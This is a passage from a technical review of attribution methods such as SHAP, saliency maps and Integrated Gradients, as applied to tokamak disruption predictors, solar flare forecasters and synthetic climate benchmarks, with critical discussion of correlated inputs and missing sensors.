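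They used two explanation methods, occlusion and saliency maps. Occlusion covers a patch of the image with a constant value, runs the network again and records the change in output. A pixel's score is the average change over all the patches that covered it. A saliency map uses gradients to measure the network's sensitivity. The group could not trace the gradient back to the image because the two extra signals interrupt the network, so they stopped at an inner layer whose rows correspond to broad bands of the input. They also discarded negative gradients. The maps therefore show where the network is sensitive, but not whether a hotter or a cooler edge raises the alarm.

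Both methods ranked radiation first and core temperature second. Density mattered little, and the two extra signals mattered only close to the alarm. Occlusion has five adjustable settings, such as the size of the patch and the value that fills it, and Bonalumi and colleagues say they looked for settings at which the two methods gave consistent results. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had chosen the settings without comparing the methods.

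The saliency maps also showed a strong gradient on the radiation rows when those rows contained no relevant signal. The researchers suspect that training had given radiation large weights, which amplify any gradient. The gradient may correctly reflect the network's sensitivity, since the network would respond if radiation appeared, but it does not show that radiation contributed to the forecast.

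Because of this bias, the main check used only the temperature rows. The group averaged the gradient around each event, separately for the inner and outer halves of the plasma. The outer average was zero in hollowing shots and nonzero in most edge-cooling shots, although the edge-cooling shots also showed a substantial gradient at the centre. Five edge-cooling shots had no outer gradient. The group explains this with an example in which the alarm had sounded about 100 milliseconds before the edge cooled, and the output was already at 1. The output had saturated, as in the pressure-gauge example, and the gradient was about a thousand times larger while the output was moving between 0 and 1.

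This was a real test, because the maps could have failed to separate two kinds of event that were not labelled in the network's training data. Many explanations are tested less strictly. For their EAST model, Chen and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients near the end of a single shot and found high scores for radiation from the core. They already knew that impurity radiation had caused that disruption, and they took the match as a sign of "favorable physical interpretability".

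However, a network that responded to any change in the image might produce maps similar to those in the JET study, because edge cooling changes the outer rows and hollowing changes the inner ones. Repeating the analysis on a network with random weights would show how much of the pattern comes from training. The timing analysis also favours short gaps, because the group measured from each event to the closest peak in the gradient.

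The larger problem is that the alarm often sounded before the edge cooling or hollowing began. The network seems to respond mainly to the radiation that precedes these events. So the maps suggest that the network is somewhat sensitive to the shape of the temperature profile, but its alarms may seldom depend on that shape.

### Inputs built from physics at J-TEXT

A heat map over raw signals still leaves a physicist to work out what each bright patch means. At J-TEXT, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this in *IDP-PGFE* by computing quantities linked to known causes of disruption and using them as inputs to a model made of decision trees. They extracted the frequency, strength and mode number of any instability from Mirnov probes, coils that pick up magnetic fluctuations. They reduced each array of radiation or density readings to three statistics describing its spread, lopsidedness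 and tail weight.

The model was trained on 1,411 shots, 212 of them disruptive. On a test set of 220 shots, it caught 107 of 110 disruptions at least 10 milliseconds ahead and raised six false alarms. Requiring 30 milliseconds of warning lowers the share of disruptions caught from 97% to 90%. With a tenth of the training data, the model did about as well as one that used raw signals and all of the data. This may be the paper's most useful result for a machine where every disruption is expensive.

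SHAP ranked the frequency of magnetic fluctuations first, followed by the lopsidedness of the soft X-ray profile, the strength of the fluctuations, the plasma current and the main magnetic field. A low frequency sometimes raised the predicted disruption risk and sometimes lowered it, because it can mean either that a magnetic island is slowing down before it locks or that there is no island. The strength of the fluctuations distinguishes the two cases. The signal from the locked-mode detectors ranked only 24th, although locked modes are a classic warning sign. At J-TEXT a mode can lock less than a millisecond before the disruption, which is too late to help. The low rank reflects this short timescale and does not show that locking is physically unimportant.

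The high ranks of the plasma current and magnetic field are more surprising. Both barely change during a shot, and Shen and colleagues found that neither shifted the forecast in a consistent direction. They attributed the high ranks to both being basic parameters of the plasma. Later work found a more specific reason for the current's high rank.

The group also used SHAP to interpret experiments, including one in which operators raised the density until the plasma disrupted. Without microwave heating, the density reached 0.79 of the Greenwald limit, an empirical rule for the highest density a tokamak can sustain. Two heated shots disrupted at 0.69 and 0.56 of the limit, either because heating had lowered the achievable density or because something else had ended the shots first. Density contributed most to the rising forecast in the unheated shot, while magnetic fluctuations contributed most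 in the heated ones, so the group concluded that heating causes a different type of disruption and does not lower the density limit.

Three shots are limited evidence for that conclusion. The scores show what the model responded to, and magnetic instabilities also appeared just before the unheated disruption, so their presence does not identify what started the process. Shen and colleagues are also inconsistent about the cause. They write in the abstract that heating triggered a disruption caused by radiation, but in their shot-by-shot analysis, radiated power contributed little to the forecast for the first heated shot. They acknowledge that much of their general interpretation of the scores is speculative.

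### A correct law in the wrong place

Shen and colleagues argued that a model could not be so accurate without learning enough correct knowledge about disruptions. A 2025 follow-up by Shen, Wen and colleagues, *Decoding the causes of high-density disruption through interpretable machine learning*, is a good counterexample. They looked at how the SHAP values for density varied with the plasma current. When the current was below 180 kiloamperes, densities above about 4 × 10¹⁹ particles per cubic metre pushed the forecast strongly towards disruption. Above 200 kiloamperes, it took higher densities to have this effect.

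This resembles the Greenwald limit, which in its usual form is

$$n_G = \frac{I_p}{\pi a^2},$$

where $I_p$ is the plasma current in megaamperes, $a$ is the plasma's minor radius in metres and the density $n_G$ comes out in units of 10²⁰ per cubic metre. J-TEXT's minor radius is 0.25 metres, so at the 120 kiloamperes of the heating experiment the limit is about 6.1 × 10¹⁹. The relation also accounts for the puzzling rank of the plasma current: its effect depends on the density, so the two share the credit, as the inputs did in the gas example.

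In shot 1080500, the operators applied magnetic perturbations from external coils, which changed the radiation profile and kept the plasma stable at high density. The model raised a false alarm, mainly because of the density. SHAP showed that the change in the radiation profile had also affected the model's output, but density outweighed it. A model that rediscovers the Greenwald density limit from data would pass most plausibility checks, but the limit is a correlation that holds under common conditions, which the operators had changed.

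The SHAP explanation was plausible and apparently faithful to the model, but an intervention on the plasma showed that the model lacked physical fidelity in the situation where operators most needed it. SHAP was most useful afterwards, when it helped to locate the cause.

The group responded by training a new model, replacing the core density and plasma current inputs with measures of edge asymmetry and density fluctuations. The model first separates disruptive from stable shots, then separates density-limit disruptions from other disruptions. On 224 test shots, the first step was right 215 times (96.0%), and the second identified 65 of 74 density-limit disruptions.

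According to SHAP, stronger density fluctuations 60–70% of the way from the centre to the edge pushed the model's prediction towards a density-limit disruption, as did a larger difference in density between the inner and outer sides of the plasma. The same kind of asymmetry in carbon radiation pushed the prediction the other way, and Shen and colleagues describe it as stabilising. The evidence does not show that it stabilises the plasma, because both asymmetries can indicate the same event, a dense, radiating cloud at the plasma's edge. A model that receives two overlapping signals can give them opposite signs even if neither has the corresponding effect on the plasma.

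It is also unclear how much the new model still relies on density. The group defined density-limit disruptions by the density at which they happened, so the second step rewards the model for inferring density from the remaining inputs, including the density gradient and fluctuations. The paper does not report whether the new model raises an alarm on shot 1080500, which would be the obvious test.

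### Comparing a transferred model with a native one

Researchers can't let a future reactor disrupt hundreds of times to train a forecaster, so they want to transfer models from existing machines. In *Cross-tokamak Disruption Prediction based on Physics-Guided Feature Extraction and domain adaptation*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) treated J-TEXT as the existing machine and EAST as the future one. J-TEXT has a round plasma, a carbon wall and shots lasting less than a second. EAST is larger, with an elongated plasma, a metal wall and shots of around ten seconds.

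The group computed the same 25 physics-based inputs on J-TEXT and EAST, and used 110 EAST shots for training, only ten of them disruptive. They tried three ways of using these shots. The simplest was to mix them with the J-TEXT data. The second, a method called CORAL, transforms the J-TEXT data so that its inputs vary together as they do on EAST. The third, a supervised version of CORAL, does this separately for disruptive and stable data. A fourth model, trained on 1,896 EAST shots, served as the benchmark.

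To compare what the models had learned, the researchers scored each input plus one if its SHAP trend matched the benchmark's. For example, loop voltage scored plus one if higher loop voltage raised the forecast in both the model and the benchmark. An input scored minus one if its trend was the opposite of the benchmark's, or if it showed no clear trend where the benchmark did. Every input scored either plus one or minus one, so the number of matches can be calculated from the total.

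| Training data | AUROC on EAST | Total score | Matching inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-TEXT only | 0.642 | Not scored | Not scored |
| J-TEXT mixed with 110 EAST shots | 0.764 | −3 | 11 of 25 |
| CORAL | 0.797 | 3 | 14 of 25 |
| Supervised CORAL | 0.890 | 7 | 16 of 25 |
| 1,896 EAST shots | 0.936 | Benchmark | Benchmark |

Encouragingly, the models that forecast EAST better also resemble the benchmark more, but the differences are small. If each match were a coin toss, 16 or more matches out of 25 would occur about one time in nine. The score also ignores the size of an effect, so a mismatch in a trivial input counts as much as one in the most important input. Shen and colleagues defend ignoring rank by arguing that physicists may weigh the warning signs differently but should agree on their direction.

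More fundamentally, the standard of comparison is another trained model, which raises false alarms on 16% of stable shots. If both models have learned the same spurious correlation, the score goes up. A high total can therefore show that a transferred model behaves like a native one, but not that either relies on correct physics.

For horizontal displacement and three measures of how lopsided the plasma is, all three transferred models showed the opposite trend to the benchmark. Before a disruption, the plasma tends to move outwards on J-TEXT and inwards on EAST, possibly because the control systems differ. An attribution can therefore be correct for one machine and wrong for another, even when the input is defined the same way on both. An engineer moving a forecaster to a new tokamak could use such mismatches to decide which inputs to drop or retrain first.

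### When an instrument fails or drifts

All of these scores assume that the instruments work, but some signals are often unusable. In *FusionMAE*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that on HL-3, a large Chinese tokamak, plasma current data were available in every shot, but valid density data were available in only 64% of shots and valid electron temperature data in 57%.

Gupta tested how missing signals affect forecasts, using TokaMark, a public benchmark built from shots on the British tokamak MAST. The task was to predict the plasma current 100 milliseconds ahead from 18 signals. Gupta trained four types of model on complete data from 200 shots and then set groups of signals to zero. Losing the measured plasma current raised the error by 140% in a recurrent network (an LSTM), 89% in a transformer and 73% in a model made of decision trees. It raised the error by only 28% in a convolutional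 network, less than the 47% from losing the currents in the control coils. The convolutional network is therefore an exception to Gupta's claim that plasma current is the most critical signal for every architecture.

Plasma current was likely to do well in this test because it is also the quantity being predicted, as Gupta acknowledges. Setting it to zero is also a harsh way to simulate a broken sensor. Zero current in the middle of a shot is unphysical, so some of the added error comes from the strange value rather than the missing information. Gupta also trained each model only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

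The choice of replacement value can reverse a conclusion. When the last quarter of each input window was replaced with zeros, the recurrent network's alarms caught none of 50 disruptions, down from 52% with working sensors. Using average values instead raised this to 100%. But every test shot disrupted, so false alarms could not be counted, and an alarm that always sounds would also score 100%.

The plasma current can score highly even if other instruments could replace the sensor that measures it. When the main current sensor failed at Alcator C-Mod, an American tokamak, operators calculated the current from other magnetic coils. Disruption prediction did not suffer, according to the MIT physicist Robert Granetz, whom Gupta cites. Gupta's models had never needed to learn to get this information from another source.

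FusionMAE trains a model to do that. The model compresses 88 signals from HL-3 into a list of 256 numbers and then rebuilds all the signals from the list. During training, Yang and colleagues hid a random quarter of the signals at each step, so the model had to infer them from the others. The rebuilt signals had an average correlation of 96.7% with the real ones. This average somewhat overstates how well the method works, because 41 of the 88 signals come from similar magnetic coils around the plasma, and when a quarter of those are hidden, the model can infer them from the 30 or so that remain. Still, with up to 20% of signals missing, disruption forecasts that used FusionMAE deteriorated more slowly than those that used the raw data.

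Yang and colleagues then ranked the signals by hiding them one at a time. If $r_i$ is the correlation between the compressed list with all signals present and the list with signal $i$ hidden, that signal's contribution is

$$c_i = \frac{1 - r_i}{\sum_j (1 - r_j)}.$$

Plasma current ranked near the bottom, which the group attributes to the magnetic coils and control currents being able to replace it entirely. The same quantity is almost indispensable in most of Gupta's models and almost redundant in FusionMAE. The machines and tasks differ, but much of the contrast arises because Gupta measured how much a finished model relies on a signal, while Yang and colleagues measured what is lost when the model has learned to compensate. Gupta's method suits someone deciding which sensor in an existing alarm system needs a backup, while someone choosing instruments for a new reactor needs something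 closer to Yang's.

Hiding signals one at a time can understate the importance of instruments that carry the same information. Losing either one changes little, so both score low, although losing both could be serious. Instruments sometimes fail together. In 300 MAST shots, Gupta found that the density instrument and a light sensor always had identical fractions of missing data, because one trigger starts both. A score for the pair would be more useful to an engineer than two separate scores.

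Filling in missing signals also changes what an attribution refers to. Suppose a forecaster runs on signals completed by FusionMAE, and SHAP gives electron temperature a high score in a shot where the temperature instrument was not working. FusionMAE inferred the temperature from the other instruments, so the score reflects their measurements. The filled-in value cannot contain anything that only the temperature instrument would have recorded, such as an unusual cold spot.

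Drift is harder to deal with than failure because a drifting instrument still produces believable numbers. If a temperature reading drifts upwards, a forecaster may raise an alarm and SHAP may correctly attribute the alarm to temperature, although nothing in the plasma has changed. Neither Gupta nor Yang and colleagues simulated slow drift. The J-TEXT researchers avoided one form of it by not using time-integrated probe signals, whose zero point shifts between shots. A reconstruction model could also help, since a growing gap between a measured signal and its reconstruction would be a reason to inspect the instrument. But the gap could also mean that the plasma has entered a state missing from the model's training data, so an operator would need an independent measurement to tell which.

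Even when all the instruments work, an average score is a poor guide to which ones a reactor can do without. Gupta notes, again citing Granetz, that arrays of magnetic loops are best at detecting locked modes, while soft X-ray cameras give the earliest sign of impurities from a melting wall. An instrument that matters for only one rare type of disruption will rank low across the whole data set, and operators do not know in advance which type will occur.

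## Solar flare forecasts and overlapping inputs

Solar flares are sudden releases of magnetic energy in the Sun's atmosphere. They are classed by peak X-ray output as A, B, C, M or X, with each class ten times as strong as the one before. Strong flares can interfere with satellite navigation and radio, damage power transmission and endanger long-distance pipelines, according to *Prediction of Major Solar Flares Using Interpretable Class-dependent Reward Framework* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026). Chaudhary, Wang and colleagues also list radiation exposure for astronauts and passengers on high-altitude flights in *Prediction of Solar Flares Using Photospheric Magnetic Field Parameters with Deep Learning* (2026). Most forecasts concern M and X flares because weaker ones rarely have significant effects near Earth.

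Flares come mainly from active regions, areas of the Sun's surface with strong and tangled magnetic fields. Since 2010, an instrument on NASA's Solar Dynamics Observatory has mapped these fields in images called magnetograms. The SHARP data set cuts out a patch around each active region and summarises its field in a list of parameters. Two of them matter most here:

$$\text{R\_VALUE} = \sum_{\text{near inversion lines}} |B_{\text{los}}|\,dA, \qquad \text{TOTUSJH} \propto \sum_{\text{whole patch}} |B_z J_z|.$$

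R_VALUE adds up the magnetic flux within about 15,000 kilometres of polarity inversion lines, where field pointing out of the Sun meets field pointing in. It includes only lines where the field is strong and changes steeply. The flux in each pixel is the strength of the line-of-sight field, $|B_{\text{los}}|$, times the pixel's area, $dA$. TOTUSJH, the total unsigned current helicity, multiplies the vertical field $B_z$ by the vertical electric current $J_z$ in each pixel and adds up the absolute values of the products. It is large when strong currents twist a strong field.

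The parameters overlap because software computes them all from the same maps. Several are sums over the patch, so a large active region tends to have high total flux, total current and total helicity. R_VALUE covers part of the flux that another parameter, USFLUX, sums over the whole patch. The total magnetic free energy (TOTPOT) is the mean free energy (MEANPOT) multiplied by the area. *The Deep Learning-Based Dual-Branch Multimodal Fusion Model for Solar Flare Prediction* (2026) cites work from 2013 in which six magnetic parameters forecast flares about as well as 21.

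### One architecture, two explanations

Wu and colleagues used data on 808 active regions, 111 of which produced an M or X flare. Each region has 40 snapshots taken over 24 hours, and each snapshot contains the same ten parameters. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to forecast whether a region would produce an M or X flare within 24 hours. They split the regions at random into training, validation and test sets, and repeated the whole procedure ten times.

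Wu and colleagues trained this architecture in two ways. The standard method penalises wrong probabilities and gives extra weight to the rarer flaring regions. The alternative gives a reward of 10 for a correctly forecast flare, 4 for a correct forecast of no flare, −20 for a false alarm and −15 for a missed flare. They compared the results using the true skill statistic (TSS), the share of flaring regions that a model forecasts correctly minus the share of non-flaring regions for which it raises a false alarm. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.

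| | Standard training | Reward training |
|---|---|---|
| TSS (mean and spread over ten splits) | 0.814 ± 0.029 | 0.829 ± 0.059 |
| Flaring regions caught | 97.0% | 93.4% |
| False alarms among other regions | 15.6% | 10.6% |
| Top input according to SHAP | R_VALUE | TOTUSJH |
| Top input's effect, region 12257 (M flare) | +0.14 | +0.24 |
| Top input's effect, region 12367 (C flare only) | −0.14 | −0.55 |

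The difference in TSS is not statistically significant (p = 0.262). The last two rows give SHAP values as changes in the forecast probability, summed over the 40 snapshots. Both models classified both regions correctly, but a space weather office would get a different explanation of the forecasts from each.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the reward scheme may favour TOTUSJH because it is steadier, following the slow build-up of energy, while R_VALUE changes quickly as new flux emerges. This physical explanation is possible, but they did not test it. The published rankings also come from only one of the ten test sets. Some of the difference between the rankings may reflect real differences in the models' behaviour, since the reward-trained model misses more flares and raises fewer false alarms.

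Other flare studies from 2026 are divided in the same way. In *Operational Solar Flare Forecasting System Using an Explainable Large Language Model*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2026) gave the same ten parameters to a network built around BERT, an older language model, and left most of BERT's weights unchanged. The network's TSS was 0.799 on patches containing a single active region, the kind that Wu and colleagues used for testing. R_VALUE ranked first in all ten data splits, although the order of the other inputs varied. Chaudhary and colleagues trained a transformer on 16 parameters. Its AUROC was 0.96, and TOTUSJH ranked first.

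Either result would seem physically plausible. Li and colleagues describe the importance of R_VALUE as consistent with the theory of magnetic reconnection, in which field lines break, rejoin and release stored energy. The importance of TOTUSJH is just as easy to explain, since twisted fields store the energy that flares release. Li and colleagues warn, however, that SHAP values are specific to a model and may not reflect physical causes.

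### Two sensors with the same reading

Equally accurate models can have different explanations. Suppose that two sensors measure the same quantity and always agree, so $x_1 = x_2$, and that the correct forecast equals the reading. The models $f = x_1$, $f = x_2$ and $f = (x_1 + x_2)/2$ then make identical forecasts on all real data, so no test of forecast accuracy can distinguish them. With both readings at 1 and a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients gives attributions of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) for the three models, in that order, and each is faithful to its own model.

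Any weights that add up to 1 give such a model, so there are infinitely many. The model $f = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ also forecasts perfectly, and its attributions are (3, −2). The second sensor gets a negative score even though the forecast always rises when that sensor's reading rises. In a flare forecast by Chaudhary and colleagues, TOTUSJH contributed +0.56 and the total flux −0.29, although both are sums over the same patch and usually rise together. The model may be using flux to correct for the size of the region, or the negative sign may be as arbitrary as the −2 in the sensor example.

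A model's final weights can depend on chance. If the model is a plain weighted sum, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, because the two inputs are always equal. The difference between the weights therefore stays at its random starting value. For example, weights that start at 0.3 and −0.1 end at 0.7 and 0.3. Many training methods also penalise large weights, which pushes the two towards an equal split.

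R_VALUE and TOTUSJH overlap much less than this. Only the cases in which they differ provide evidence for some combinations over others. The whole data set has 111 major-flare regions, so a change in the training method could easily outweigh that evidence. This probably explains the result of Wu and colleagues, but it has not been proven.

### What to put in place of a missing input

Shapley values add a further choice, because the calculation needs the model's output when some inputs are missing. The marginal version fills the gaps with values drawn from the data without regard to the inputs that are present. The conditional version draws only values that are consistent with them, as in the gas example, where density was enough to infer temperature. In symbols, if $S$ is the set of known inputs, $\bar S$ the rest and $X$ a random case from the data, the two versions are

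$$f_S^{\text{marg}}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad f_S^{\text{cond}}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

They agree when the inputs are independent. For the model $f = x_1$, with both readings at 1 and an average reading of 0 as the baseline, they do not:

| Known readings | Marginal output | Conditional output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor 1 only | 1 | 1 |
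| Sensor 2 only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values** | **(1, 0)** | **(0.5, 0.5)** |

The marginal answer correctly shows that the model does not use sensor 2, but the calculation runs the model on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are unphysical because the sensors disagree. SHAP also creates unphysical inputs in a fusion forecast when it replaces the core temperature but keeps the pressure. The conditional version avoids such inputs but gives half the credit to sensor 2, which the model does not use.

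Partial overlap produces a milder version of this error. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works out the conditional values for a weighted sum of two standardised inputs with correlation $\rho$. An input with a weight of zero still receives

$$\phi_1 = \frac{\rho}{2}\,\beta_2 x_1,$$

where $\beta_2$ is the weight of the other input. At a correlation of 0.9, with both inputs and $\beta_2$ equal to 1, the unused input gets 0.45 and the used one 0.55.

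Researchers have argued over the two versions since Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. They defined SHAP with conditional averages but approximated these with marginal ones, using the simplifying assumption that inputs are independent. Aas, Jullum and Løland then developed better approximations to the conditional values. They argued that marginal values can give incorrect explanations when inputs are highly correlated, as Heskes, Sijben and colleagues (2020) recount in *Causal Shapley Values*.

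Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, replied that the marginal average, supposedly an approximation, was correct. They distinguish a quantity in the world from the number entered into a program. Anyone can change the number for R_VALUE in a file without changing TOTUSJH, even if the two cannot vary separately on the Sun. To explain the program, it is enough to know that its inputs cause its output, and the marginal average is exactly the expected output after such a change. Rozenfeld goes further and calls the conditional version fundamentally flawed. For two inputs, it amounts to averaging an account in which the first causes the second with one in which the second causes the first, even if neither is true. Rozenfeld regards the unphysical inputs in the marginal version as a practical problem that better methods can at least partly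 fix.

That seems too optimistic for models with heavily overlapping inputs. The marginal values of $3x_1 - 2x_2$ are exactly (3, −2), so a better calculation would not change them. They describe the formula correctly, but its large opposing weights have no effect on any real forecast. The conditional values are (0.5, 0.5) for this model and for every other model that makes the same forecasts, so explanations of equivalent models no longer disagree, but they also cannot be used to tell those models apart.

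Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2020 that the choice between marginal values, which are "true to the model", and conditional values, which are "true to the data", should depend on the purpose. This is the most useful position for a forecasting office. Staff who want to know whether a corrupted R_VALUE would upset the forecast need marginal values, because the calculation tests the model on that kind of input. Conditional values are the right choice for finding out what R_VALUE alone indicates about the coming forecast. They are harder to compute because they require an estimate of how the inputs vary together. In the data of Wu and colleagues, that estimate would cover 400 numbers per region (ten parameters at 40 times), with only 445 regions for training. Wu and colleagues describe inputs as "included or excluded" without specifying what replaces an excluded one, which makes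 their scores harder to interpret.

Neither version shows what would happen on the Sun. Heskes and colleagues offer a third that uses known causal relationships among the inputs and separates an input's direct effect on the forecast from its effect through other inputs. It would help little with R_VALUE and TOTUSJH, because it would give the marginal value again. Both inputs summarize the same magnetic field, so neither causes the other, and changing one in the calculation should leave the other unchanged.

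### Overlap in time

Measurements also overlap over time, because an active region changes little in 36 minutes and consecutive snapshots are nearly the same. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) proves that SHAP does not always meet the paper's standard for explanations in this situation. Under that standard, an explanation must match a diagram of the model's dependencies, with an arrow from an input to the forecast only if that input still carries information about the forecast once all the other inputs are known.

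The proof uses a series in which each reading depends partly on the one before, and a model that uses only the latest reading, so the earlier reading should get no credit. Conditional SHAP gives it some because knowing the earlier reading changes the expected value of the later one. The paper argues that marginal SHAP does too, for the same reason, but a marginal Shapley value is always zero for an input that the model does not use. In the paper's experiment, KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating SHAP, gives the earlier reading 0.00.

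Another example in the paper shows that the theorem still holds for marginal SHAP. In this example, the later reading is an exact multiple of the earlier one, and the model contains an extra term that is zero whenever this relation holds. The term never affects a real forecast, yet KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients both give the earlier reading a score of 0.20. The formula $3x_1 - 2x_2$ has the same problem, because it equals $x_1$ plus twice the difference between two identical readings.

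The standard itself can miss inputs that overlap perfectly. If two sensors always agree, neither adds information once the other is known, so the definition gives neither one an arrow, although the forecast depends on them. The paper favours methods that replace missing values with realistic ones, but two of the three it tested, FIT and WinIT, gave a score of zero to an input that the model used. The theorem is best read as a reason not to interpret a nonzero SHAP value as a direct dependence. The flare studies partly avoid the problem by adding up each parameter's scores over all 40 snapshots, but the totals don't show which hour mattered.

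### Dropping, grouping and comparing

The simplest remedy is to remove overlapping inputs before training. When only one of two overlapping inputs remains, its attribution score represents both. For example, if TOTUSJH, a measure of current helicity, is removed, a high score for R_VALUE could partly reflect helicity.

Chaudhary and colleagues cut 25 parameters to 16 to eliminate "redundant or irrelevant features", but they scored each parameter separately by how well it distinguishes flaring regions. Two identical parameters would get the same score, and both would stay. The final 16 still include total flux, total current, total helicity and total free energy. The group also chose the cut-off scores that gave the best results on the test set, so the reported skill is probably somewhat too high.

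Removing inputs can reduce accuracy. Wu and colleagues obtained a TSS of 0.814 with all ten parameters and 0.719 without R_VALUE and the area of strong field. Li and colleagues removed R_VALUE alone and retrained their network, and the TSS fell only from 0.720 to 0.692 on test sets that included patches with several active regions. They present the fall as support for the SHAP ranking, but it is smaller than the typical variation between data splits (about 0.04). The trained network relies heavily on R_VALUE, but retraining without it lowers the TSS only slightly because the other nine parameters evidently contain most of what it contributes. Similarly, FusionMAE could recover the plasma current from other signals.

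Grouping keeps all the inputs but gives one score to each overlapping set. In the two-sensor example, the pair gets a score of 1 under every model that forecasts correctly, including $3x_1 - 2x_2$. The marginal and conditional versions of the score also agree, and the calculation never uses inputs where the two sensors' readings differ. The score no longer distinguishes one sensor from the other, but the forecasts could not be used to distinguish them either.

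Inputs to flare forecasts can overlap even when they are grouped by physical meaning. *PRESOL* (2025), a web tool for flare forecasting, sorts the SHARP parameters into four physical categories. It puts total flux with the global magnetic parameters, and total helicity and free energy with the indicators of energy and instability. These categories make sense to a solar physicist, but the totals in both grow with the size of the region. A Shapley calculation that replaced one category and kept the other could still create a region with very large flux and almost no free energy.

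*GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) forms the groups automatically. It measures the statistical dependence between every pair of variables, clusters the variables, and divides each group's history wherever its behaviour changes. Each combination of a group and a time segment then gets one Shapley value. Kim and Park tested the method on data from motion sensors, power transformers, heart recordings and share prices by hiding the highest-scoring values first and measuring how much the model's error grew. It did better than five other SHAP methods on all four data sets. On the transformer data, its score fell from 25.9 to 18.2 when each variable formed its own group.

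The test and the method both hide values by replacing them with averages, so both can produce unphysical inputs. Kim and Park also ran a test on artificial data with known answers, but they acknowledge that it may favour their method because the answers were themselves groups of variables over time segments. Automatic grouping can also miss obvious overlaps. For the S&P 500 share index, it grouped the day's opening, lowest and closing prices but left the highest price in its own group, although the four are almost identical. None of the flare studies here computed SHAP values for groups of magnetic parameters, so a solar physicist would have to check the groups as well as the scores.

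A third remedy is to explain many equally good models and report the range of their scores. If R_VALUE ranked first in all of them, its importance would not depend on which model happened to be trained. Li and colleagues' ten networks agree on R_VALUE, but they share an architecture and a training method, and their training data overlap. Wu and colleagues' reward-trained model has a different top input. Li and colleagues' operational system averages the probabilities from its ten networks, so its Shapley values are the averages of the ten networks' values. Averaging makes the scores steadier, but it hides any disagreement that a range would show.

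Wu and colleagues could make a wider comparison using models they have already trained. To check that the exact rewards did not matter much, they retrained the model with 37 different reward settings, each on all ten data splits. In 32 of the 37, the average TSS was within 0.03 of the best. They published SHAP results for only one setting. Computing them for the rest, and for standard models with different random starts, would show whether the choice between R_VALUE and TOTUSJH depends on the training method or varies from run to run. Climate researchers can test the effect of correlation more directly, using artificial data for which they know the correct attribution.

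### Magnetic fields inside the highlighted regions

Some flare models take the magnetogram itself as input, so an explanation highlights part of an image instead of ranking parameters. Researchers have often noted that the highlighted areas lie near polarity inversion lines. In *Explainable AI for Solar Flare Prediction*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2026) replaced this visual check with measurements. They trained a convolutional network on 2,699 patches to forecast flares of class C or above within 24 hours, and it reached a TSS of 0.748.

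They used Grad-CAM, which weights each feature map from a late layer of the network by the average gradient of the output with respect to that map, then adds the weighted maps to form a coarse heat map. The group kept negative values, which mark areas that lower the forecast, and selected the areas with the strongest values of either sign. They then computed 16 magnetic parameters inside these areas, inside the standard SHARP area and inside a narrow zone around the inversion lines, and trained new models on each set of parameters.

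For a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, the TSS was 0.54 with parameters from the highlighted areas, 0.55 with the SHARP area and 0.43 with the inversion-line zone. The highlighted areas do contain meaningful physical information, as Zheng and colleagues conclude, but the test does not show that the convolutional network uses that information, because it measures what new models can learn from the areas. Almost any large area of strong magnetic field would contain much of the same information, and Zheng and colleagues attribute the inversion-line zone's poor result to its small size. A fairer comparison would use random areas of the same size and field strength, or areas highlighted for an untrained network.

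Their other measurement compares areas that raise the forecast with areas that lower it. If $N_p$ and $N_n$ are the numbers of pixels with strong outward and inward field, the polarity imbalance is

$$\text{PII} = \frac{|N_p - N_n|}{N_p + N_n}.$$

The polarity imbalance is 0 when the two polarities are equal and 1 when only one is present. In regions that went on to flare, the areas that raised the forecast had a typical imbalance of about 0.33, or two pixels of one polarity for each pixel of the other, while the areas that lowered it had an imbalance close to 1. This contrast is more informative than the retrained models because it uses the sign of the network's own heat map, and it fits the established view that mixed polarities favour flares.

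The match between the heat map and mixed-polarity areas is still only a correlation. These areas also tend to have steep gradients, strong currents and high helicity, so the network could be responding to any of these. To narrow this down, Zheng and colleagues could replace a mixed-polarity area in a magnetogram with a single-polarity area of similar size and strength from another active region, then run the network again to see whether its forecast depends on the mixture. The edited field would have to join smoothly at the edges, or the network might respond to the seam.

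## Climate test problems with a known correct explanation

Nobody knows how much each magnetic parameter contributes to a solar flare, so flare researchers can compare SHAP scores only with theory and with one another. Climate researchers have partly avoided this problem by inventing the system that a network has to learn, so they can calculate each input's true contribution and compare it with the explanation point by point.

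### An invented climate on realistic maps

In *Neural network attribution methods for problems in geoscience*, Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022) modelled their test on a common task, predicting a region's climate from global sea temperatures. They generated a million maps, each with 458 ocean points on a ten-degree grid. The values are random anomalies, or departures from the normal temperature for the season, but they have the same correlations between points as observed monthly temperatures, so the maps contain broad warm and cold patches like real ones.

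The output is a sum of local functions, each of which depends on the temperature at one point:

$$F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_{458}(x_{458}).$$

Each local function is a line with five bends. Its slopes are random but resemble those at neighbouring points. Every function passes through zero, so average ocean temperatures produce an average output. The slopes can differ between warm and cold anomalies, which is realistic because El Niño and La Niña, the warm and cool phases of the tropical Pacific, do not have equal and opposite effects on rainfall elsewhere.

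With an all-zero map as the baseline, the true contribution of point $i$ is $C_i(x_i)$. If $C_i$ has a slope of 1 up to an anomaly of 1 and a slope of 3 beyond it, an anomaly of 2 contributes 1 + 3 = 4.

The group trained a network with six hidden layers on 900,000 of the maps. On the other 100,000, the network explained slightly more than 99% of the variance in the output, compared with 65% for a linear regression. This accuracy matters because the correct explanation comes from the formula, while the explanation methods are applied to the network, so the comparison is fair only if the network closely reproduces the formula.

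### Which methods recovered the contributions

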